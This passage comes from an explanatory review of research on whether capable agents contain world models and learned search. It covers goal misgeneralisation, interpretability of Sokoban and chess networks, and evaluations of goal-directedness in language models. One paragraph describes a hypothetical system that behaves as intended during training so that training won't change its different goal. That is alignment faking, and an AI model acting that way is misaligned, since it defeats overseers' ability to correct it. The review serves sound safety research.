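| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Blue |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Blue |

A perfect agent switches from red to blue at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 0.7. If δ is 0.4, the agent may take the worse bet whenever its chance of success is at least 60% of the better one's. That is true only at k = 7, so the agent might switch at k = 8 instead, and the observer would estimate 0.8. More attempts narrow the range of possible estimates.

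The bound is loose for rare events. At depth 101, it allows an error of 0.014 on a probability of 0.01, so even a perfect agent need not represent the event as possible. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues proved that agents that optimize only for the next step need no model. Such an agent only has to identify the action more likely to work, and it would choose the same one whether the chances were 70% and 40% or 90% and 10%.

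Most of the information comes from the variety of goals. Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. A policy that pursues one fixed goal and looks only at the current state is a list of 20 actions, one per state, which can contain at most 46 bits of information. Describing the world's rules can take up to 1,900 independent probabilities. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model still had a low average error that shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals.

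### Containing a model and searching with it

The theorem concerns what information a policy contains. Richens and colleagues state that it does not show that the agent uses its model to plan. A table listing the right button for every bet about every step would satisfy the theorem, and anyone could extract the world's rules from it, but the table would never search. Such a table would be impossibly large for a realistic world, so a compact network that handles all the same bets is probably calculating something, though this inference is not part of the proof.

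The result is easy to overread because researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that they apply it to predictive models, video generators and learned simulators. A theorem about planning would need a stronger conclusion. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) describes a theorem that some researchers hope for: any system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very likely has both an internal model and a search process. Thomas Kwa had offered a prize connected with this problem, but nobody had proved the theorem when the post appeared.

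Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Their proof shows that an agent competent at all these goals must have the information a model would contain. But ordinary training could put that information into the policy, so the proof doesn't rule out training without an explicit model.

Later work disputes how realistic the assumptions are. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent that acts only on its current state and goal cannot keep a fixed success guarantee as goals get deeper. For example, if an agent's chance of success at each subgoal is 99% of the best possible, its chance of completing 100 subgoals is 37% of the best possible, and for 500 subgoals it is under 1%. Such agents eventually stop meeting the earlier theorem's condition, which weakens the claim that the model becomes arbitrarily accurate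 as goals get deeper.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. When a website requires a login, for example, an agent has to know what the login button does, but it can be wrong about most of the other links. For a transition with a probability of 50%, a depth of 20 and a failure rate of 10%, their error bound is 0.06, compared with 0.17 from the original formula. However, their certification procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent in an environment where that probability is already known.

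Other replies extend the theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that agents must learn their environment even if they randomize their actions, provided that δ is below one half, although the estimate is less precise. The proof also needs fewer goals. The ten-attempt bet covers all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure, but Cifuentes can use goals that offer a choice between only two sequences. His results also cover worlds that the agent sees only in part. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) covers such worlds too, but assumes that the world restarts after each episode. None of these results shows that the agents use search.

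### Learned optimisers and unintended goals

A system that searches might pursue the wrong objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) examined this risk in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A thermostat is not an optimiser in this sense because it does not search. If training produces a network that is an optimiser, they call the network a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective the *mesa-objective*.

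Training rewards behaviour, so it cannot distinguish between objectives that lead to the same behaviour. If every training maze has its exit in a green room, an agent that seeks exits and one that seeks green rooms earn the same reward. In a maze where the exit is far from the green room, better planning makes the second agent reach the wrong room more reliably. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that varied tasks and pressure to keep a network simple could favour learned search, because a short search procedure can replace many separate rules. However, amortised planning reduces the computation needed when the agent acts, which works against learned search.

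They also describe a system that has a different goal, understands that it is being trained, and behaves as intended so that training won't change its goal. The system must consider what happens after training ends, so long-range planning matters far more here than in the green-room case.

A system can learn an unintended goal without a built-in planner. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained model-free agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin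 at random in just 2% of the training levels made this much rarer.

In another of their games, the reward came from opening chests, each of which required a key. Training levels had more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In levels with more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they didn't need.

The CoinRun agents may have had a stable goal of reaching the right-hand end, or only a habit of running right. Starting them to the right of a level's end would help distinguish the two. An explicit planner avoids pursuing the wrong goal if its designers write the correct one into its cost function. But MuZero learns to predict rewards from experience, so it could associate the reward with the end of the level, as a reactive policy does.

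### What the Sokoban and chess networks add

*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimiser as having both a search process and an explicit objective. The Sokoban network has something like a search process, since it extends paths, drops those that fail and acts on the rest. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) presents its study of the network as a first step towards detecting mesa-optimisers, working out their goals and changing them.

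The network's behaviour is consistent with a stable goal. On levels that it solved only with extra thinking time, it delayed the small rewards for placing the first three boxes and placed the last box sooner. Its goal also matched the intended one in all the levels tested. But the studies report no separate part of the network that stores the goal and could be changed to give it a new one. The goal seems to be built into the planning, because the encoder starts paths at the targets.

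Erik Jenner, who led the first study of look-ahead in Leela, considers its results only mildly useful for AI safety. Safety researchers worry most about a general search process that could serve many objectives and has a compact representation of the current one. He thinks Leela probably doesn't have this. Any search inside Leela would be specific to chess and might work without representing the goal of winning. The forgotten puzzles are another reason for caution, because Leela can find a winning move internally and still play a safer one.

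### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Poor performance can mean that a system doesn't pursue its goal, or that it lacks the skill to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by comparing a model's result with what its own skills should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result)

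One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings. Suppose random choices give an average of 15 cm, and a model's measuring skill would allow 18 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores 0.5, because that is halfway between the two. A model with poor measuring skills can still score 1 by making full use of them.

Everitt and colleagues estimated each skill from a separate subtask. They also tested persistence. In one task, they disrupted the model's building work with a 20% chance of a random action and a 20% chance of an irrelevant Wikipedia excerpt. In another, a tower of 15 blocks fell partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up.

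Most of the models did not use their skills fully. They often took too few measurements, although most could estimate a block's height well when that was the whole task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use. The tests date from spring 2025 and left out reasoning models, which kept making up the environment's replies, so the scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The method remains useful because it shows that a model can have the ability to plan without making the effort to do so.

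*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigated grid mazes and reasoned in writing before each move. The model's moves got worse as the mazes grew larger and denser, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial.

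The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. Surplus keys attracted the agent in Langosco and colleagues' game in a similar way, though here the attraction was usually too weak to stop the model from reaching its goal.

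Probes recovered a rough map of the maze and part of a plan. A probe correctly predicted the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses.

The researchers also asked whether the model's mistakes fit its apparent beliefs about the maze. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map they had decoded, which suggests that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than the lack of a goal. But overall, the real maze predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, so the decoded map can't be an exact record of the model's beliefs. Changing activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes worked, did not alter the model's moves, so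 the study doesn't establish that the decoded plans guide its behaviour.

### Long tasks and unfamiliar games

The leading systems of 2026 can pursue some goals for a long time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. In May 2026, METR estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

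ARC-AGI-3 tests skill in unfamiliar games, where a system must work out the rules and the aim by playing. People can solve all of them. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best score from a leading model was 0.50%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software.

Neither result shows how much of this ability comes from look-ahead inside the network. A system working on a long task can write out its reasoning, run code, see what fails and try again, which can replace much of the internal foresight. The software around the network also matters. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with different software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.
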